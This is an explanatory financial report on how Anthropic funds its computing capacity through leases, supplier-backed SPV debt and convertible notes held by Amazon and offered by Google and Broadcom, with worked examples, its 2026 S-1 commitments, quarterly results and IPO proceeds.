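# How Anthropic pays for computing capacity with convertible notes and Broadcom's backing

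## What Anthropic is financing, and the financial terms needed to follow it

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, gets much of its computing capacity on credit, some of it from the chip and cloud companies that supply the capacity. The details became public in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market. Shao (2026) examined the filing in *Dario Amodei wants 'a country of geniuses in a data center'*, published in the magazine Fortune on 4 November. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying for a large batch of leased equipment. Google and the chip maker AMD tie some of their funding to Anthropic's use of their hardware. These arrangements let Anthropic get capacity without paying the full price upfront, when it had already promised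 to pay $895.4 billion for data centers. Shao calls the financing precarious because suppliers might have to pay out on their guarantees just as weak demand for AI cut their own sales, and because analysts do not expect Anthropic to have access for long to investment-grade funding, the cheaper lending open to borrowers with good credit ratings.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the phrase "country of geniuses" for AI that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners across most fields and runs as millions of copies at once. The copies could work separately or together, and much faster than people do. They would all need chips to run on, and Anthropic is borrowing to pay for that computing capacity.

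Epoch AI, a research group, reads the same kind of deal more calmly. Its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which analyzes Anthropic's arrangements up to August, concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Lenders seem willing to advance cash against an AI company's future payments, at least when a more established supplier carries part of the risk. Epoch AI asked whether Anthropic could raise the money in the near term, whereas Shao asked who pays if demand disappoints, so they disagree less about the facts than about which question matters.

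### Why Anthropic rents its chips

Compute means the chips, networking and data-center capacity used to train and run AI models. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, according to Epoch AI. It could not have paid for that investment out of its earnings. Borrowing the whole sum in its own name would also have been hard, because lenders had little evidence of how the company would hold up through a change in technology, competition or regulation, and they charge higher interest when they are unsure.

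Leasing solves part of the problem by spreading the payments over several years, while the chips are earning revenue. Lenders can seize the equipment if the payments stop. Chips also age quickly, but a company that rents them for five years can return them afterwards, and someone else bears the risk that they have lost value.

The filing shows how heavily Anthropic relies on renting. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The first figure covers six months of spending and the second covers many years of future rent, but the gap is far too wide for that difference to explain. Anthropic may not keep renting everything, as the filing also contains plans for it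 to set up its own data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

The drawback of a long lease is that the company must pay rent whether or not it has customers. Amodei described this risk in February, saying that a company that buys capacity to match its growth forecast can go bankrupt if the forecast is off by a single year (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). An AI company can stay more flexible by renting compute on short terms, but this costs more than capacity under a multi-year contract.

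Four kinds of business stand between Anthropic and a working chip, and it helps to keep them apart:

- A chip supplier designs or sells the hardware. Broadcom develops Google's specialized AI chip, the TPU, together with Google, and sells it in racks with the networking to connect them. (Broadcom's own documents call its custom AI chips XPUs.) Nvidia and AMD sell a more general type of chip, the GPU.
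- A cloud provider, such as Amazon or Google, runs data centers full of chips and sells the use of them. Its customer never has to own or install a rack.
- A data-center developer has a site, a power connection, permits and the ability to manage construction. It usually provides no chips at all. TeraWulf, which is developing one of the sites meant for Anthropic, is an example.
- A lender puts up money and wants it back with interest. Banks, insurers and private-credit funds (investment funds that make loans directly to companies) all do this for AI equipment.

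Some companies have more than one role. Google designs TPUs, runs a cloud business, funds Anthropic, and has promised to cover some of the rent on data centers that other firms are building for Anthropic. Broadcom supplies chips and has also agreed to lend money.

### The terms, worked through on a $100 rack

In a made-up example, an AI company wants to use a $100 rack of chips for five years. Under a *lease*, someone else buys the rack and the AI company rents it for $25 a year, or $125 in total. The extra $25 is what the AI company pays to avoid spending $100 upfront. When the lease ends, the owner still has the rack, which may be worth something or nothing by then.

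The rack's owner is often a *special purpose vehicle*, or SPV, a company that the parties create for one transaction. In this example, the SPV is a chip-leasing company that borrows $100, buys the rack, leases it out and uses the rent to repay its lenders. Epoch AI explains that putting the lease, hardware and debt in one company lets lenders see exactly which payments and equipment stand behind their loan. It also lets a supplier that offers help fix in advance when the help begins and how much it can cost. The rack serves as collateral, meaning that the lenders can have it sold if the AI company defaults (stops paying).

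Some lenders to an SPV take more risk than others. Suppose that $80 of the $100 is *senior debt* at 6% interest and the other $20 is *junior debt* at 9%. The rent of $25 a year is enough to pay off both over five years, with a little under a dollar a year to spare. In a default, senior lenders are repaid first. Say the AI company stops paying soon after the rack arrives, and the rack sells for $60. The senior lenders take the entire $60 and lose $20, and the junior lenders get nothing. If the rack had sold for $90, the senior lenders would have recovered all $80 and the junior lenders $10. Bankers also call these two layers first lien and second lien. A lien is a legal claim on property.

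*Residual value support*, also known as a backstop, is a supplier's promise to make up part of the shortfall when leased equipment sells for too little after a default. Suppose the rack's supplier promises to bring the proceeds up to the $80 of senior debt. If the rack sells for $60, the supplier pays $20, so the senior lenders are repaid in full and the junior lenders still lose their $20. The supplier pays nothing at the start, and never has to pay if the AI company pays its rent.

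The supplier's maximum loss falls as the rent comes in. After two years the senior debt on the rack is down to about $51, so if the rack were worthless, the supplier would owe $51 instead of $80. The likely loss may not fall, because the rack has been losing value over the same two years. If it now sells for $40, the supplier owes $11. If a newer generation of chips has pushed the price down to $20, the supplier owes $31, which is more than it would have paid in the first example. The support also doesn't eliminate risk. Andrew Giudici of the credit-rating agency KBRA told Shao that it moves a portion of the risk to the supplier, so lenders have to assess the supplier's own credit and how much of the loss the promise covers.

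A *credit rating* is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D. Ratings of BBB- or better count as investment grade. This threshold matters because many insurers and pension funds, which hold a great deal of the world's money, are allowed to buy little or no debt rated below it. An agency can rate a particular debt as well as a company, so the senior $80 on the rack, backed by a strong supplier, may be rated investment grade even if the AI company would not earn that rating by itself. The junior $20 has no such backing, so its lenders have to rely on the tenant and the resale price.

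A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day, and an *off-balance-sheet obligation* is one that the company must meet but does not list there. The SPV owns the rack and owes the $100, so the loan belongs on the SPV's balance sheet and not on the AI company's. capefearadvisors makes this point about Anthropic's first chip-leasing deal in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. But under US accounting rules, a tenant generally has to record a lease of more than a year as a liability once it has the use of the equipment, at the present value of the remaining rent. At 8% interest, five yearly payments of $25 have a present value of almost exactly $100, so the AI company ends up showing a debt of about the same size as the loan it avoided. Park's description of the hardware as "entirely off its corporate balance sheet", in *Anthropic SPVs stack $71 billion in chip lease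 debt in 60 days*, is therefore too strong.

An AI company's signed lease stays off its balance sheet until the rack arrives. Anthropic had $321.4 billion of leases that were signed but had not yet started. These leases are a type of *commitment*, a contractual promise to pay for future compute. A commitment may depend on conditions, and the balance sheet may not show it as debt.

The last two terms belong to a different way of paying. Suppose the supplier keeps the rack and leases it directly to the AI company, without an SPV. When the first $25 of rent is due, the supplier accepts a *convertible note* instead of cash. This is a loan that can turn into shares of the borrower on agreed terms, in this case one share for every $5 owed. If the shares later trade at $8, the supplier can convert the note into five shares worth $40. If they trade at $3, it is better off keeping the loan and waiting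 for its $25. The AI company saves cash today, but its existing shareholders will own a smaller share of the company if the supplier converts.

Convertible notes can also change a company's reported profit without any cash moving. If the shares rise from $5 to $8, an AI company that carries the note at market value must book a loss of about $15. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, attributes Anthropic's very large net loss for the first half of 2026 to an accounting charge on convertible notes, but adds that the company was losing money anyway.

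*Capitalized interest* is interest that the borrower adds to the amount owed instead of paying it in cash. At 10% a year, the $25 note grows to $27.50 after one year and to about $40.26 after five, because the added interest also earns interest. If the added interest can convert too, the supplier's claim grows from five shares to about eight. An AI company that pays its rent in these notes can use the rack for years before it pays any cash, so the supplier is in effect lending it the rent.

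### The events of 2026

Anthropic had two of its main arrangements in place months before it published anything about them, so outsiders had to rely on filings by the companies it does business with. Anthropic then filed a Form S-1, the registration statement that a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, and attached 33 exhibits, including the contracts with its suppliers. It blacked out large parts of these, including the price of the chips and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares, so the structure of the deals is easier to establish than their exact cost.

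- 31 March: Anthropic's agreement to issue convertible notes to Broadcom took effect, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.
- 1 June: Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC in confidence.
- June: investors closed the financing of the first chip-leasing company, by Park's dating.
- 26 October: the public could read Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for the first time. The same day brought news of a second chip-leasing company, in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026).
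- 2 November: Anthropic updated its prospectus with Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Shao's article followed two days later.
- 18 November: Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each, for listing on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT, with trading due to begin the next day.

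## What Anthropic has promised to pay, and what it earns

The public figure for Anthropic's commitments rose from $518 billion in late September 2026 to $900.9 billion by mid-November. Part of the increase came from new contracts, but the later totals also include more kinds of contract, so the company was signing deals more slowly than a comparison of the two figures would suggest.

### How the total grew

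The first figure comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus, which Reuters described in September. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, gives the amounts for six partners. Anthropic owed at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and about $161.2 billion on leases of Broadcom-related equipment. It also expected to pay more than $20 billion for capacity from AMD and up to $84.5 billion to xAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. These amounts add up to $518 billion only with the xAI deal at its maximum, though Anthropic could cancel most of that deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic had to pay about 80% of the $518 billion however much compute it used, and the Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom contracts make up almost exactly that share.

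By 20 October the press had details of a draft that put the bill at up to $750 billion. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, this included up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud providers, and up to $150 billion for deals still being negotiated.

Anthropic published its S-1 six days later and left the total blank, but it disclosed some of the parts. Its purchase commitments with a fixed or minimum amount rose from $54.6 billion at the start of the year to about $265.6 billion by 30 June, as Global Data Center Hub reports. Leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion over the same period. Agreements that Anthropic signed or changed after June added about $245 billion. The two June figures and the later agreements add up to $832 billion, but that sum counts some contracts twice.

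Anthropic supplied the missing figure for its commitments, $895.4 billion, in an amendment on 2 November. The figure covers purchase agreements and leases, including leases that have not started and deals made after 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, the latest figure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

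The $895.4 billion leaves out compute deals without a fixed dollar commitment. Anthropic estimates it could pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under those deals as suppliers deliver the capacity. Most of this is probably for Google TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion. With these deals, its plans come to more than $1 trillion.

### How much of it is debt

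Most of this money does not appear as debt on Anthropic's balance sheet. The debt listed there includes money the company has already borrowed, such as through convertible notes, and the remaining rent on equipment it already uses. The $900.9 billion consists of leases and purchases and does not include the notes.

A company does not record a lease in its accounts until the lease begins, so it does not record the lease on the $100 rack before delivery. For a purchase commitment, the company records the cost as the supplier provides the service. Anthropic made such a commitment in its cloud contract with Amazon, promising to buy a minimum amount of service over ten years.

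### Who receives the money, and when

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the November minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which together are about 31% of the $895.4 billion. The other amounts below come from the September and October drafts, and some have probably changed since.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
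| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same; Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| Broadcom-related leases | About $161.2 billion (September draft) | Five years per lease | Neither side can cancel except in a default |
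| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion (October draft) | | Partly conditional |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Up to $84.5 billion (September draft) | Through 2029 | Either side can end most of it at 90 days' notice |
| AMD | More than $20 billion (September draft) | | Conditional |

These lines add up to about $628 billion. Most of the remaining roughly $267 billion is presumably for data-center and power leases, and for increases since the drafts. The minimum for Google alone rose from $111.1 billion in September to $114.5 billion in the October S-1 and $121.3 billion a week later.

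In return for the Amazon commitment, Anthropic gets access to as much as five gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Anthropic announced the deal as worth more than $100 billion over ten years.

The payments are heaviest from late 2027 through 2030. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 (the 2 November amendment had put this at $69.8 billion). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, which leaves about $381 billion for the 39 months from October 2027 to December 2030, or roughly $117 billion a year. The remaining $449 billion or so falls between 2031 and 2045, an average of about $30 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue will have to be much larger by 2028 to 2030 to cover the payments due in those years.

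The payment schedule runs to 2045, which Global Data Center Hub attributes to power and data-center contracts with initial terms of 20 years and prices that rise annually. Some of these also pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap, so the final bill could be higher than it now appears from the contracts.

### Firm and conditional promises

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or nearly a quarter, is less certain than the rest. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), these contracts either include a right to terminate or depend on conditions that the parties must meet before service begins, such as the supplier securing financing, facilities or regulatory approval. For instance, part of the Lambda contract ends if Lambda cannot lease the building it needs, and the Nscale and AMD deals depend partly on financing.

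Only about $4.3 billion of this conditional money is due by September 2027, out of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expects to pay by then. The other $65.5 billion is firm, so Anthropic could not save much in the first year by letting the conditional deals lapse. It could save more after that.

If a supplier can't raise the money it needs, Anthropic owes nothing but gets no chips. Anthropic warns in the amended filing that suppliers who lose their financing may delay, reprice or reduce capacity it has already contracted for. Losing capacity would be welcome if demand for Claude had fallen, but if demand were still growing, Anthropic would have to find replacement capacity at short notice. Its third-quarter results show how expensive that can be.

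### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16,956 million, about twelve times the $1,382 million of a year earlier and 47% more than the $11,555 million of the second quarter. Compute and infrastructure expense grew faster, by 77%, to $9,863 million. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million. (Operating profit is what remains of revenue after the costs of running the business, before interest and changes in the value of financial instruments.)

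*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to two items. The company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program, which lowered the reported result although no money left the company in the quarter.

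The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term compute, including the premium for renting at short notice. Even a modest premium would have been enough to cause the loss. If the same capacity had cost 11% less, Anthropic would have saved about $567 million and broken even. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The donation charges seem to have done more than compute expense to turn the profit into a loss. Compute expense rose by about $4.3 billion, but revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so Anthropic had about $1.1 billion more left after paying for compute than in the second quarter. Its other costs rose by about $2.6 billion, and the donation charges could explain most of that increase.

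Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out certain costs, fell from 19% to 15%, and the company blames this mainly on the short-term compute. Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. That is still much less than in 2025, when it spent $1.60 on compute for every dollar of revenue.

Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds the capacity it has under long-term contracts. It plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open, so the higher cost should be temporary if they open on time and demand doesn't exceed capacity again.

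The net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion. About $21.9 billion of it involved no cash and came from an increase in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, mistakenly attributes the loss largely to computing costs.

Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's has about tripled each year.

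### The SpaceX contracts

Anthropic has two contracts with SpaceX. Under the first, it pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a reduced fee in May and June 2026, and either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports these terms from SpaceX's IPO filing. Together, the two contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That would be $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

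Both contracts have an initial period before anyone can give notice. This period ends in January 2027 for the first contract and in March for the second, so the earliest they can end is early April and the end of May, respectively.

Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would give up this capacity first, because it costs more per month, on average, than any other contract Anthropic names and is the only one that either side can end so quickly. But SpaceX could also withdraw. Anthropic is due to pay for nearly all of the $213.8 billion of conditional capacity after September 2027, months after SpaceX could have left. If SpaceX withdrew, Anthropic might have to replace a large block of chips before much of its planned capacity was ready.

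The amount Anthropic has paid SpaceX is less certain. SpaceX disclosed that a customer it calls "Customer B" provided $5,028 million, or 34.5%, of its third-quarter revenue. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic, but neither company has confirmed this in its filings. Anthropic doesn't name the provider of its short-term compute, but its bill for that compute in the same quarter was $5.0 billion, close to the amount SpaceX received from Customer B.

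The contracts also fit this identification. Revenue of $5,028 million is about $1.7 billion a month, which is more than the first contract costs and less than the two together cost at full delivery. This is consistent with SpaceX still adding capacity under the second contract. The identification is plausible, but it rests on Bloomberg's report and on figures that happen to agree.

### Next year's payments against revenue and cash

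In early November, Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in commitments over the following twelve months. Four times its third-quarter revenue is about $67.8 billion, so at that pace its entire revenue for the year would fall about $2 billion short of those commitments and leave nothing for salaries or other costs.

This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's revenue has been changing too fast for one quarter to represent a year. The same calculation in the third quarter of 2025 would have given $5.5 billion, but Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone. If revenue keeps growing, next year's will be higher than $67.8 billion.

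Growth seems to be slowing, as Nolan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. According to Cape Fear Advisors, this was the first quarter to add less revenue than the one before. Price cuts and discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) had reached $65 billion by the end of July. Revenue for the whole quarter was only slightly above that rate, which suggests that August and September brought little growth, unless Anthropic calculates its run rate differently.

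Revenue could also fall, while most of the payments are fixed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of revenue came from services that customers pay for as they use them, much of it without a long-term contract. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in those months came from customers who violated its usage policy, and stricter enforcement could reduce that revenue. However, Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

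Next year's compute bill could be lower than the $69.8 billion if suppliers deliver late, because many payments start only when the capacity is ready. It is more likely to be higher if Anthropic keeps renting from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion of the sum to longer-term firm contracts, and another $4.3 billion is conditional. The remaining $20 billion or so would not cover a full year of both SpaceX contracts, which would cost about $37 billion at full delivery.

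Spending $69.8 billion wouldn't keep compute spending growing at the rate Epoch AI has measured, either. The third-quarter expense comes to about $39 billion a year, so a fourfold increase would take it to nearly $160 billion. Payments and accounting expenses don't always fall in the same period, but the gap is wide enough that Anthropic would still have to buy much more capacity to sustain that growth.

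Anthropic can draw on reserves and credit as well as revenue to make next year's payments. On 30 September it held $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion. These total $146.7 billion, or 2.1 times the $69.8 billion due next year.

The stock-market listing then brought in much more. Before fees and expenses, Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a separate sale of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Some of this money came from companies that Anthropic has promised to pay for compute.

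The proceeds and the September cash and investments together come to about $250 billion, not counting what Anthropic has spent or earned since. That is three and a half times the $70.7 billion due in the first year, so a shortage of cash in 2027 is unlikely even if growth stops. But it is only about 55% of the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, and Anthropic will have to get the rest from customers, new investors or lenders.

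## Convertible notes held by Amazon and offered by Google

Some of the money for Anthropic's compute comes from the companies that sell it the compute. Amazon has lent to Anthropic since 2023, and on 30 September 2026 it held all of Anthropic's outstanding convertible notes, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*. Google and Broadcom have agreed to buy more notes, and in November seven suppliers bought shares.

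### Amazon's notes

Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). In early 2026, some of these notes became preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of common stock if a company fails. On 30 June, Anthropic still owed $6.2 billion on the rest.

Amazon can exchange that $6.2 billion for 1,840,444,962 shares, or about one share for every $3.37 owed. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes these terms from the final prospectus of 19 November. The agreement fixes the number of shares, so the value of Amazon's claim rises with the share price. At the offering price of $83, the claim was worth about $152.8 billion, nearly 25 times the debt.

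With an ordinary loan, by contrast, Anthropic would owe $6.2 billion plus interest whatever its shares were worth, and the higher the share price, the fewer shares it would have to sell to raise the money. The table leaves out interest.

| Share price | Value of Amazon's 1.84 billion shares | Shares Anthropic would have to sell to repay $6.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $3.37 | $6.2 billion | 1,840 million |
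| $20 | $36.8 billion | 310 million |
| $74 | $136.2 billion | 84 million |
| $83 | $152.8 billion | 75 million |

Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78, with a midpoint of $74. It priced them at $83 instead, which added about $16.6 billion to Amazon's claim. The seven suppliers had promised a fixed $26.0 billion, so at $83 they received about 38 million fewer shares than they would have at $74.

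Amazon also has some protection if the shares collapse. The notes that remain after the offering convert at the lowest of $3.37, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price. If the shares fell below $3.37, which is 96% below the offering price, Amazon would receive more of them for the same debt.

Amazon cannot convert all its notes at once, because its agreement caps its ownership of Anthropic at 12% and Amazon chose not to waive the cap. Notes for about 293 million shares converted at the offering. The notes for the other 1.55 billion shares became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Room opens when Anthropic issues more shares or Amazon sells some of its own. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted by maturity.

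The cap must apply to a total larger than the outstanding shares, presumably one that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding shares by Cape Fear Advisors' count, which would otherwise breach the cap. The shares from its preferred stock alone came to about 12.4%, and some notes could still be converted. Without any cap, Amazon would own 23.6%.

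Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry almost no votes, but they have the same economic rights as the Class A stock that the public bought. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as Class N stock, which the company issues mainly to business partners. Class N stock generally becomes Class A when the holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. Google also holds Class N stock, under a cap of 14.99%.

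### How a rising valuation increased the 2025 loss

Anthropic lost about $42 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* that $8 billion of this was an operating loss. The other $34 billion was an accounting charge on the funding it had raised from investors. Dina (2026) gives the same figures for the net loss and the charge in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

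The charge comes from fair-value accounting, the method behind the $15 loss on the $25 note in the rack example. At the end of each period, the company re-estimates what its notes are worth and records that amount as a debt. The table shows the same note over three years. For simplicity, it leaves out interest and sets the note's value equal to that of its five shares.

| End of year | Share price | Value of the note | Effect on that year's profit | Cash paid |
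|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $25 | None | $0 |
| 2 | $8 | $40 | $15 loss | $0 |
| 3 | $6 | $30 | $10 gain | $0 |

If the AI company also lost $4 on its operations in year 2 and broke even in year 3, it would report a net loss of $19 in year 2, when investors raised their valuation of it, and a profit of $10 in year 3, when they lowered it. If the supplier then converted the note into five shares, the $30 debt would disappear from the balance sheet without the company ever having paid cash on the note.

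The charge still reflects a real cost. Over the three years the company reported a total loss of $5 on the note, the difference between the $25 of rent it avoided and the $30 of shares it gave up. Its other shareholders bear that cost by owning less of the company.

The same thing happened to Anthropic on a larger scale in 2026. Changes in fair value made up $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes. By the end of September the charges for the year had reached $94.3 billion, which Anthropic attributed to its rising valuation. Because these charges use no cash, the operating result is a much better guide to whether the company can pay for its compute.

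Before the listing, the charges also depended heavily on estimates. Anthropic valued Amazon's notes at $130.5 billion on 30 September, while Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion. (Amazon's figure in its June filing was $97.9 billion, according to INDmoney.) Cape Fear Advisors expected some difference, because a borrower takes its own credit into account, but could not explain a gap of $15.7 billion, which is almost twice Anthropic's operating loss for all of 2025.

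Valuing the notes requires less estimation now that the shares trade publicly. At the $83 offering price, the notes were worth about $22.3 billion more than Anthropic's September figure, so its fourth-quarter results will probably include a charge of roughly that size if the shares end the year near that price. While the rollover notes are outstanding, each $1 change in the share price should move Anthropic's reported result by about $1.5 billion in the opposite direction.

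Amazon records increases in the notes' value in other comprehensive income, a category separate from ordinary profit. In the first quarter of 2026, however, its profit included $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings. Of that, $12.3 billion came from revaluing the holdings upward, which Amazon attributed to a new Anthropic funding round and the conversion of some notes into preferred stock, according to Fortune (2026).

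### The notes still to come

According to press coverage of the filing, Amazon, Google and Broadcom have agreed to buy a further $77 billion of notes. Broadcom's share is $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only to pay rent on chips. The other $35 billion comes from the two cloud companies, most likely $15 billion from Amazon and $20 billion from Google.

Amazon's $15 billion was the amount remaining at 30 June from a facility with a $20 billion limit. Amazon had used the other $5 billion to buy preferred stock in Anthropic's Series H funding round. It also bought $5 billion of stock from the previous round, Series G, in the same quarter, which brought its total investment in Anthropic to $18 billion.

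Google's facility is for $30 billion. An agreement from March 2026 gave Google the option to buy up to $10 billion of stock at the offering price, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that any purchase would reduce the facility by the same amount. Google used the option in full in November, so it has at most $20 billion of notes left to buy. If the split above is right, the $77 billion figure already accounts for this purchase.

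Each supplier's money depends on a different condition:

| Supplier | Notes still available | What makes the money available |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $15 billion | Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity |
| Google | At most $20 billion | Anthropic reaches revenue targets |
| Broadcom | $42 billion | Rent falls due on leased chips |

Another article by Cape Fear Advisors, also titled *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports that Amazon's facility opens in stages as Amazon meets its milestones for delivering chips. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, which would put the expiry in May 2029. This schedule suits Anthropic fairly well, because its bills also grow as capacity arrives. Weak sales alone would not stop the funding. If Amazon delivered late, Anthropic would be short of both chips and funding, and after a long enough delay part of the facility could expire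 unused.

Google's money can help a growing Anthropic expand faster, but it is less useful in a downturn. If revenue fell short of the targets, Anthropic would lose income from customers and funding from Google at the same time, while its minimum payments to Google stayed the same. An investor assessing how Anthropic would get through a bad year should probably not count on the $20 billion at all.

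Rijo found that Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and capacity amounts in the contracts it published, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the conditions are. Google's targets might be far below what Anthropic already earns, or they might require several more years of rapid growth.

### The November offering

The money from the stock-market listing has no such conditions. Anthropic pays no interest on it, never has to repay it, and could start using it as soon as the sale closed on 20 November.

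Anthropic also raised far more than it had planned a few days earlier. On 17 November it expected to offer 825 million shares, including about 24 million from existing holders. It increased the offering to 980 million when it set the price, and the banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million. At $83 each, the 1,127 million shares came to $93.5 billion, including almost $2 billion for the existing holders, according to Anthropic. With the suppliers' $26.0 billion, the two sales raised $119.5 billion. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a lower total of $107.3 billion because it dates from before the banks used their option.

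The banks kept about 56 cents per share, or roughly $620 million of Anthropic's part of the proceeds. This left Anthropic about $117 billion before other expenses, which would cover one year of its compute commitments at the average annual rate due between October 2027 and the end of 2030.

The suppliers bought their shares in a private sale alongside the public one, at the same price:

| Buyer | Amount | Shares | What it supplies |
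|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | Cloud capacity and TPUs |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | GPUs |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | GPUs |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | TPU racks |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Memory for AI chips |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Cloud capacity |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million | Chip manufacturing |

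Part of the $26.0 billion is funding that suppliers had already offered. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5.0 billion of Anthropic's stock as part of a hardware supply contract in July, and its $2.5 billion purchase counts towards that. Nvidia had disclosed a year earlier that it might invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors thinks Nvidia's purchase is that investment, but no filing has confirmed it. Google's $10 billion replaced notes that it would have had to buy if Anthropic met its targets, so Anthropic now has that money without having to meet them.

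*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the overlap between Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and lenders. This overlap raises the question of how much of their own sales the suppliers are funding. When Google buys $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Anthropic spends the money on Google's cloud, Google has funded its own revenue.

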